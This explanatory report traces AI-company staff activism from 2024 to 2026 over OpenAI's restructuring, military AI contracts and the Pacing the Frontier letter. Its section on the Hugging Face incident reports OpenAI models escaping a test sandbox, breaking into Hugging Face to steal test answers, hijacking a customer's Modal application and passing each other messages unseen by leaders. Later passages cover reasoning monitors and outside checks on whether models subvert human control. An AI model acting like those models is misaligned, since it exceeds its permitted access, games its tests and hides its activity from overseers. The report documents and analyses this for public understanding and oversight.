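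The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, but both it and the shareholders can remove them. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. While the nonprofit holds 26% of the shares, a removal it opposes would need votes from the holders of about 90% of the remaining shares. Removing directors over its objection will become easier if new share issues shrink its stake.

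Jennings and Bonta also gained more regular oversight of OpenAI. Its senior executives must be available to meet with their offices every quarter, and the company must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights. It must also pay for any experts the two offices hire to study such a transaction.

### What the signatories said afterwards

Hedley and three colleagues from advocacy groups published their assessment in November. They still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission, but called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. They most regretted that the nonprofit had lost the right to govern AGI, which had been the point of founding OpenAI as a charity.

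They worried most about the people who would use the new powers. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board, so nearly the same group would be supervising itself. The nonprofit's right to extra shares could also tempt it to favour speed over caution. An unpublished document from September 2024 apparently defined some of the safety committee's powers, so outsiders could not tell how far those powers went.

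The four said that signs of good faith over the next year would include full-time staff for the committee, a chief executive for the nonprofit who was independent of the PBC, and a new nonprofit director with relevant expertise. Paul Christiano's arrival in September 2026 appears to match the last of these. It came about seven weeks before the deadline the attorneys general had set for a second director who was not on the PBC's board.

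### The Musk verdict

Musk's case reached trial in the spring of 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), his lawyers argued that OpenAI had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" and enriched insiders, and OpenAI's lawyers answered that his $38 million in donations had come with no conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

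Former insiders' testimony did some damage to Altman's reputation. UNB reports that several witnesses described him as lacking transparency, and that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley raised concerns about his truthfulness. Both had been directors, not employees, but their complaint resembled the one Markov had made in his declaration a year earlier. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), so even the most convincing account of what OpenAI had told its recruits would not have changed the verdict. Altman kept his job, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the company, by then valued at $852 billion, as on track for one of the largest share listings in history.

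The attorneys general's terms did not depend on the lawsuit, so they survived Musk's defeat.

### What the former employees added

It is hard to tell from the timing of the May reversal who caused it. Charities and labour leaders had petitioned Bonta on 9 April, two days before the brief and eight days before the open letter, and both attorneys general were already in talks with OpenAI. Musk had been suing since the previous year. Comparing OpenAI with its rivals doesn't help, because no charity controlled any of them.

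The attorneys general almost certainly decided the outcome, since they could have sued to block the restructuring. Taylor acknowledged in October that OpenAI had made several changes as a result of discussions. The nonprofit would probably have kept some control even if no former employee had spoken.

The evidence that former employees influenced the details is stronger. Their brief and letter both stressed the Charter's promise to stop and assist, and a lawyer in Jennings's office later called the Charter one of the key concessions the office had won. They also asked for the mission's priority to be written into the PBC's founding document, and it was, though only for safety and security. These matches are fairly specific, but they don't prove influence. The Charter was public, so any competent lawyer for the state could have found it, and the talks were private.

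The former employees could also say that they had taken jobs at OpenAI because of its structure, which the charities arguing about the nonprofit's assets could not. OpenAI repeatedly told Bonta that its critics were making competitors' arguments, and Musk did own a competing AI company. That accusation was harder to make against Markov, who would lose money if the lawsuit succeeded, or Kokotajlo, who had been ready to give up most of his family's wealth to speak.

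Unlike the critics of the exit contracts, the former employees lacked support from people still at the company. No current OpenAI employee signed the letter, and current staff had a financial reason to want the restructuring, which would replace their capped and complicated equity with ordinary shares. The former employees therefore depended on two officials who could reject the restructuring.

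## Staff letters on military uses of AI, 2024 to 2026

Military contracts drew much more open opposition from current staff than OpenAI's restructuring had, first at Google DeepMind and later at Google and OpenAI together.

### The DeepMind letter of May 2024

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders got Google to promise that the lab's technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. They also hoped an independent ethics board would govern its use, but the board met only once. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI team, and Google's cloud business came to sell DeepMind's technology to governments and militaries along with its other services.

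In April 2024 TIME reported that Google was supplying cloud computing and AI directly to Israel's defence ministry. The work came under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon had signed with Israel in 2021. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, then signed a letter dated 16 May. They wanted DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a body to keep such users out in future. They linked to the report about Israel but said their letter was not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict.

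Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered at a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service legally bound its cloud customers. But the signatories worried about what customers did with general-purpose AI, which DeepMind had not designed as a weapon. Several Google workers also told TIME that the company could see little of how governments used its cloud, so it might not know if they broke the terms.

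Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the three demands, according to four people with knowledge of the matter. Ibrahim's answer rates as a "statement" on the five-grade scale. The signatories had appealed to Google's AI Principles, which ruled out weapons, applications likely to cause "overall harm", and technology whose purpose violates international law or human rights. But the principles allowed some harm if Google judged the benefits much greater, and did not forbid sales to militaries.

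### The union drive

Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and some DeepMind staff in Britain began trying to form a union. Management can ignore a letter, but British law can force it to negotiate with a union that has enough support.

The staff made their formal bid in May 2026, a week after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. As Nolan reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026), 98% of the laboratory's members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) supported it. They asked Google to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, as representatives of about 1,000 London staff. They also wanted Google to:

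- stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI;
- restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- create an independent ethics body;
- let individuals refuse, on moral grounds, to work on a project.

Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionize". That was fair, because only existing CWU members had voted, and the union did not say how many there were.

On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). John Chadfield of the CWU complained that managers had left the meetings to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a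 government body that can trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites a WIRED report.

At the start of December the organisers were still waiting to vote. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number of staff the union would represent at 1,200. Management argues that the union could negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, not over which contracts the company takes. This is a serious obstacle, because compulsory recognition in Britain guarantees bargaining on only those three subjects. Google could agree to discuss more, and the researchers would have some leverage to persuade it, since they are hard to replace and Gemini needs constant maintenance.

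### Anthropic's refusal

In 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to develop military prototypes of their models. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sought to put the models on classified networks. It wanted contracts that permitted "any lawful use", according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*.

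Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. It would not allow its Claude models to carry out mass surveillance of people in the United States or to power fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. It objected to such weapons partly because it thought the technology was not yet reliable enough to avoid harming Americans, according to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

The surveillance exception mattered because surveillance law has a large gap, and a contract that permits every lawful use would have the same gap. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can legally buy commercial data about Americans from brokers and feed it to AI systems. Once a model combines records of where a person goes, what she reads online and how she spends her money, they reveal much more than they do separately.

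Talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon collapsed on Friday 27 February 2026, reportedly over the analysis of bulk data about Americans. The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and did so in March. It also ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

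OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the collapse. Earlier that week, Altman had said that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would not let its models be used in autonomous weapons. He was already negotiating the deal when he said this, according to Hvylya, which cites The Atlantic.

### We Will Not Be Divided

By then, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing a joint open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. It had just over 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). A day later, WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counted 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI. The total eventually approached a thousand. An early count in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* found that about half the signatories had given their names.

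The signatories asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and keep refusing the same two uses of their models that Anthropic had excluded: domestic mass surveillance and "autonomously killing people without human oversight". Unlike the DeepMind staff in 2024, they did not ask their employers to stop working with the military, so people who supported most defence work could sign.

The signatories were also trying to solve a coordination problem. If Google expects OpenAI to accept the Pentagon's terms, then refusing them would lose Google the contract, and the military would get its AI anyway. OpenAI can reason the same way about Google, so both may accept terms that neither likes. The signatories thought the Pentagon was exploiting this. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as writing that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none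 of us know where the others stand".

A public list of names could show each company that its rival's staff objected too. But the signatories could not bind either company, and they did not threaten to strike or resign. Once OpenAI had signed, Google had less reason to hold out.

More than 100 Google AI employees sent a separate letter to Jeff Dean, now the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits, according to The Decoder. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position.

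### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published extracts from its contract on 28 February and said the agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Critics quickly noticed that the extracts restricted the use of "private information" but did not mention data that anyone can buy. Altman answered questions on X that weekend.

By Monday 2 March, Altman had asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a post Altman wrote to employees that day and later made public. He said OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

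The table compares the terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which contains both the original extracts and the update.

| Subject | Published on 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
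| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | The department "understands" that the ban covers it |
| Use by intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | Permitted within existing intelligence law | Excluded without a new agreement, according to OpenAI, which did not publish the wording |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law or department policy requires human control | No change |

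The line about purchased data was the most important addition because it addressed the main gap critics had found. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the models for certain kinds of mass surveillance.

Other lawyers thought the new wording still left too much room for surveillance. It forbids only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. Suppose an analyst has the model search purchased location data for a foreign suspect's contacts, and the search also returns the movements of thousands of Americans. The Pentagon could say it had not intended to watch them. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, thought the amendment was an improvement but said the government could "drive a truck" through the word "intentionally". Brad Carson, a former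 general counsel of the US Army, suggested that "tracking" and "monitoring" might mean only repeated observation, which would leave single searches unrestricted. The published terms do not define "personal or identifiable information", so it is unclear whether they cover anonymised records that a model could easily match to names.

The weapons clause attracted a different criticism. It prohibits only what existing rules prohibit, so it requires human control only where they do. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the contract by rewriting them. OpenAI also runs the models only in the cloud, and says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. Running models only in the cloud would keep them off a drone, but a model in a data centre might still choose the drone's targets. The Center for AI Safety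 reads the agreement as allowing AI to do everything from choosing a target to striking it.

Outsiders cannot settle these disputes, because OpenAI has published only parts of the contract. The Intercept (2026) complained that the company's muddled messages that week had raised more questions about how far it would go for the government. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the update dealt with the questions the first version had left open. He added that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, according to TechRadar.

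In September, documents from a freedom-of-information lawsuit gave outsiders another reason for doubt. Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that the Pentagon had wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase came from an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract, and another document showed the company had accepted that version on 6 February. OpenAI said the text was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. According to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The Pentagon later said that no current contract with OpenAI contained the phrase.

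The March amendment counts as a written change on the five-grade scale. It doesn't get the highest grade because no outside party has confirmed its full terms or that the Pentagon is following them.

### Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, announced on 7 March that she had resigned over the agreement. She accepted that AI had an important role in national security, but wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Fortune, 2026). In a later post she called it "a governance concern first and foremost" (The Next Web, 2026).

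Many news reports overstated Kalinowski's seniority. The Decoder (2026) first called her the hardware and robotics chief, then added a correction that other people led both divisions. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) gives her title as member of technical staff.

Her resignation cannot have caused the amendment, which OpenAI had announced five days earlier, but it does show that the new wording had not satisfied everyone at the company. The amendment could hardly have met her main complaint, that OpenAI had rushed the original contract, because OpenAI negotiated the amendment even more hastily.

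### Google signs anyway

Google reached its own agreement in late April 2026, allowing the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". News of the talks had leaked, and about 600 employees had already written to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to refuse. The letter later had about a thousand signatures. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

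The contract states that Google's AI "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Bullock added that Google must remove any Gemini safety filters that block something lawful the government wants to do. He had seen no such term in OpenAI's contract, though OpenAI had published less of its text. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thought Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

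Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the memo did not mention the new agreement, and that many colleagues had never heard of it. A company spokeswoman said in April that Google supported the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. On the scale, this outcome counts as another statement, and this time the company also signed the contract that staff had opposed.

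Some of them left. Kanchwala reports in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, had resigned by July. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on making power grids more efficient, stopped work the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. In her farewell letter, quoted in Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), she urged colleagues to "stay human". That week several other DeepMind employees told the BBC they had recently resigned or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

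Liguori did not change the military contracts, but she did get a concession on DeepMind's employment agreement, which forbade researchers to disparage the company for the rest of their lives. She broke the ban by publicising it. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that about two weeks after she resigned, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Google had already changed new employees' contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), and by December it was preparing to amend the old ones.

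As with OpenAI's exit contracts in May 2024, the demand was specific and easy to meet, and it affected colleagues who had no strong views about the military. Google has made a written change for new employees but has so far given existing staff only a promise. Liguori probably deserves most of the credit for the promise, although Google was also facing a union ballot, which gave it another reason to avoid looking vindictive.

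### Why the two companies responded differently

*We Will Not Be Divided* asked OpenAI and Google to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's terms, but neither did. OpenAI improved its contract within three days. Google had about six times as many signatories, but two months later it accepted apparently weaker terms.

The most obvious difference between OpenAI and Google is their customers. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal, and ChatGPT is easy to replace with a rival chatbot. Google sells many products that are harder to give up, and its agreement received much less attention. The DeepMind researcher thought the company hoped people had "moved on" after the backlash against OpenAI.

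OpenAI's employees probably had some influence too. The company is far smaller than Google, so its 93 early signatories made up a larger share of the workforce, and Altman gave his explanation to staff before he made it public. But he was also facing angry customers, reporters and lawyers that weekend, and the public record doesn't show how much of the effect came from staff. The employees may have sped up an amendment that OpenAI would have made anyway.

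The employees had less to do with the amendment's content. They had objected to mass surveillance in general, while the amendment dealt specifically with commercially acquired data. That issue had come up in Anthropic's negotiations, and outside critics raised it again after reading OpenAI's extracts.

Anthropic's public refusal also gave people a standard by which to judge OpenAI's contract. The companies' 2025 agreements with the military had caused no comparable revolt. But Google also saw from the punishment that followed what could happen to a company that refused. Its managers could tell staff that rejecting the Pentagon's wording would create legal and business risks, and could point to Anthropic as a recent example.

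The Pentagon also gave up little by accepting OpenAI's amendment. One official told Axios that the added language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". OpenAI could therefore satisfy its critics without losing the Pentagon as a customer.

### Should employees decide defence policy?

Pentagon officials argued that the department, acting under the law, should decide matters of national security, and that a private company should not dictate them. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut a budget, but nobody elected the employees of Google or OpenAI. Those who sign letters may not speak for most of their colleagues, and many live outside the United States, including Liguori, an Italian working in London.

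OpenAI made a similar case for its own agreement. It said that AI developers needed to work closely with "the democratic process", and that the military needed strong models because potential adversaries were adopting AI too. According to Fortune, Altman warned companies against abandoning democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Someone who holds this view can still worry about surveillance, but would want Congress to forbid it. They would not want to leave the matter to whichever supplier has the most determined staff, because the next employees to block a government project might have very different politics.

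These are good reasons not to give employees the final say over what the armed forces do, but weaker reasons for an employee to help with work she thinks is wrong, or for a company to sell its product for every lawful use. Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon free to buy from another company, which it did within hours. Appeals to the law are also less persuasive where the law is out of date. Congress wrote the main surveillance statutes long before an AI model could turn a data broker's files into a detailed picture of someone's life.

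The objection is strongest against the DeepMind union's demand that Google end all use of its AI by the US and Israeli militaries, since that would put the employees' judgment in place of two elected governments'. It is weaker against *We Will Not Be Divided*, which accepted military work within two limits, and against Kalinowski, who mainly wanted more time for deliberation. It barely applies to the union's proposal that individuals may refuse a project on moral grounds, because if an engineer declines to work on a targeting system, her employer can still assign someone else.

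## The Pacing the Frontier letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation, July to December 2026

In July 2026, employees at the companies where staff had protested against military contracts went to the government for help. This group was larger than the earlier one, which had wanted the companies to refuse a government request.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a set of computers with no direct internet access, and left out some of the safeguards it applies to its public products. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had reached the internet anyway and broken into Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. They had also taken control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service.

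According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had been leaving one another messages on an internal server since 12 May. In late May, a team at the company noticed some of this, along with internet access that the models should not have had. But the leaders who dealt with a failure of the same server in early July did not know about the messages. The tests resumed, and within a week the models had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

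Some employees had seen a warning sign about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who could have acted on it had not understood what was happening. OpenAI says it is now setting clearer rules for when staff must escalate such concerns and who can stop a run.

### One request to Washington

On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called Pacing the Frontier. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise it. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

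In automated AI development, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If each generation helps build the next, progress could become too fast for people to understand or control. The signatories thought society might then need more time, but that competition would stop any company or country from slowing down alone.

The letter's signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. They set no deadline for the government and did not describe the tools or say what should trigger their use. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some experts imagine something like nuclear arms control, in which each side can verify that the others are keeping to the same limits.

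The letter's loose wording let people sign who disagreed about a great deal, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Seventy signatories left comments. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces them, along with the list of signatories at launch. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe AI was advancing dangerously fast yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on development. Danny Sawyer, a Google scientist, feared pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

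Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, admired this breadth. He argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could agree to build a brake without agreeing on when to use it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, was much less impressed. He complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could mean keeping today's models inside their sandboxes or stopping later ones from wiping out humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and thought the ambiguity was deliberate.

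### The signatories and their bosses

The launch list had 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names. Notebookcheck counted 1,293 on 30 July, and Willison recorded 1,324 a few days later.

In June 2024, only four current OpenAI employees signed the right-to-warn letter, all anonymously. When the Pacing the Frontier letter launched, 330 people from OpenAI signed it, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, along with four of his cofounders and Jan Leike. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind, also signed.

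OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement by the next day. OpenAI wrote that at some point the world would need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman then told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

| Company | Signatories at launch | Estimated share of staff | Management's position |
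|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | The chief executive signed and the company endorsed the statement |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | The company endorsed the statement and helped with its wording |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | Demis Hassabis had proposed a body to test models before release |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Mark Zuckerberg criticised rival companies' talk of "doom" |

The shares come from a calculation that Mowshowitz quotes. It uses slightly later counts and staff numbers from LinkedIn, and it appears to compare signatories from all of Google with the headcount of DeepMind alone, so it is only a rough guide. About 4% of staff across the three companies signed, about the same share as signed Google's Maven letter in 2018.

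### Is it pressure if the chief executive signs?

The statement put almost no pressure on Anthropic's management. On 4 June, nearly eight weeks earlier, the company had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, so employees who signed were supporting its existing policy and took little risk.

OpenAI's position was similar once it had endorsed the text. Both companies could use the signatories' central argument as an excuse. If no company can slow down alone, a company that continues at full speed is only responding to its rivals, and the government is to blame for the lack of a way to slow down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected: "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that the charge stings because the signatories include people who set the pace.

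The companies cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down. Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google both mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. But that law does not stop a company from delaying its own models, and OpenAI was already doing so when the statement appeared. This suggests that a company can slow down alone for a few weeks, but it is much more doubtful that one could do so for a year while competitors caught up.

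The 62 signatories at Meta were in a different position because they were disagreeing with Zuckerberg. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg told The New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". The signatories were a small share of Meta's employees.

The 267 anonymous signatures also suggest that some people at the four companies did not feel safe signing by name, although others may just have wanted privacy. The statement may later have helped employees who wanted to go further, since a manager would presumably find it awkward to discipline someone for saying that AI was advancing too fast after the chief executive had signed a warning about it.

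### OpenAI pauses some of its training

Altman said that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 26 August, the company said it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on the latest models it meant to release. It had moved staff to security and safety work, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. When training resumed, automated monitors would read the stronger models' reasoning. If a monitor raised one of its most severe alerts, staff were to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

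OpenAI said these practical changes had considerably delayed its research. Nolan links the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to the concern that employees had expressed in July. The incident itself is a better explanation, because OpenAI had already accepted slower research in its first disclosure, a week before the statement. OpenAI may also have been following its own rules. Outside experts told Nolan that the breach might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has pledged to stop development until it has better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

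OpenAI did not stop developing stronger models either. On 8 September it told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. Two days before telling reporters this, it had described its largest reinforcement learning run as on hold. Both statements can be true, since reinforcement learning is only one stage of training. But anyone who had read only the earlier statement would have thought OpenAI was being more cautious than it was.

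### Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon was among the letter's signatories at launch. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, mostly at OpenAI.

"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. He said that staff at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. Staff at Anthropic had, he said, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as careful. He also said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) describes his complaint as echoing concerns that others inside and outside the industry had already raised.

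Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to make it do so eventually: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that colleagues were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China, and used that fear to justify pushing ahead.

Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before his equity there would have started to vest, so he gave up all of it. He could therefore say that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had just publicly criticised that company as well. His sacrifice was different from Daniel Kokotajlo's in 2024, because Kokotajlo had risked equity he had already earned, while Coxon lost what anyone would lose by resigning that early.

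His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Most resignation letters disappear from the news quickly, but the reaction of people who still worked at Anthropic probably kept this one there. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team to solve the same problem.

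Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Marks wrote that developers carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that they still had no reliable way to align their systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon's account of what people at Anthropic believed, but that is not quite the same as agreeing that the company was acting irresponsibly. Someone can think AI is extremely dangerous and still stay because they believe a careful company should be among the leaders, which is roughly the view Coxon was attacking. Even so, it was rare in the industry for current research leaders to support a departing colleague's warning. When Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, his criticism was the word of someone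 who had left. Anthropic could not dismiss Coxon's warning as the view of one unhappy newcomer, because two of its research leaders had just endorsed much of it.

However, management had little to grant, because Coxon's complaint was about a race between companies, which Anthropic could leave but not end. According to Huamani (2026), the company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

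### The chief executives respond

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that he was matching Anthropic's pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Altman's promise was more specific than anything in the July statement, and it concerned OpenAI's own conduct.

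Amodei publicly called for AI development to slow down that month. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the call. Hassabis's support was not very surprising, since on 14 July he had proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight to test models before release, with voluntary reviews that could later become binding. Musk's support was less expected, since his company, xAI, was conspicuously missing from the July signatories, according to Mowshowitz.

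These endorsements count as statements on the five-grade scale. The heads of four rival companies said publicly that slower AI development might be better, which few people would have predicted a year earlier. But the endorsements did not oblige any of the four companies to delay a model.

On 29 September President Trump met company leaders at the White House and published an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that they include independent audits and "robust internal controls", and concludes that the United States was staying with self-regulation.

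In November Amodei went further in the second part of an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He outlined a law that would require the leading companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on their premises. It would also let the government block risky training. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would directly slow the process the July signatories feared. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

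### What the evaluators received

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the four organisations' staff "embedded assessors". Depending on the project, they may see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible.

Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that tough tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how any removals affect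 its conclusions.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including problems that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work.

These are serious projects, but none of the organisations has as much access as an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of them had access to OpenAI's Slack. Only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. "Imagine being an 'employee'" who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers, she said.

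The rules about conversations matter most for insiders. OpenAI keeps a list of employees who may speak to Apollo, and it must be involved before anyone else has a substantive discussion with the assessors. If an engineer who wasn't on the list had seen the models' message board in May, worried that nobody was acting on it, and gone to an assessor, the company would have found out that she wanted to talk. The 2024 right-to-warn letter asked for a confidential route to an independent organisation with expertise in AI. OpenAI now has such organisations in the building, but has not given its staff that route.

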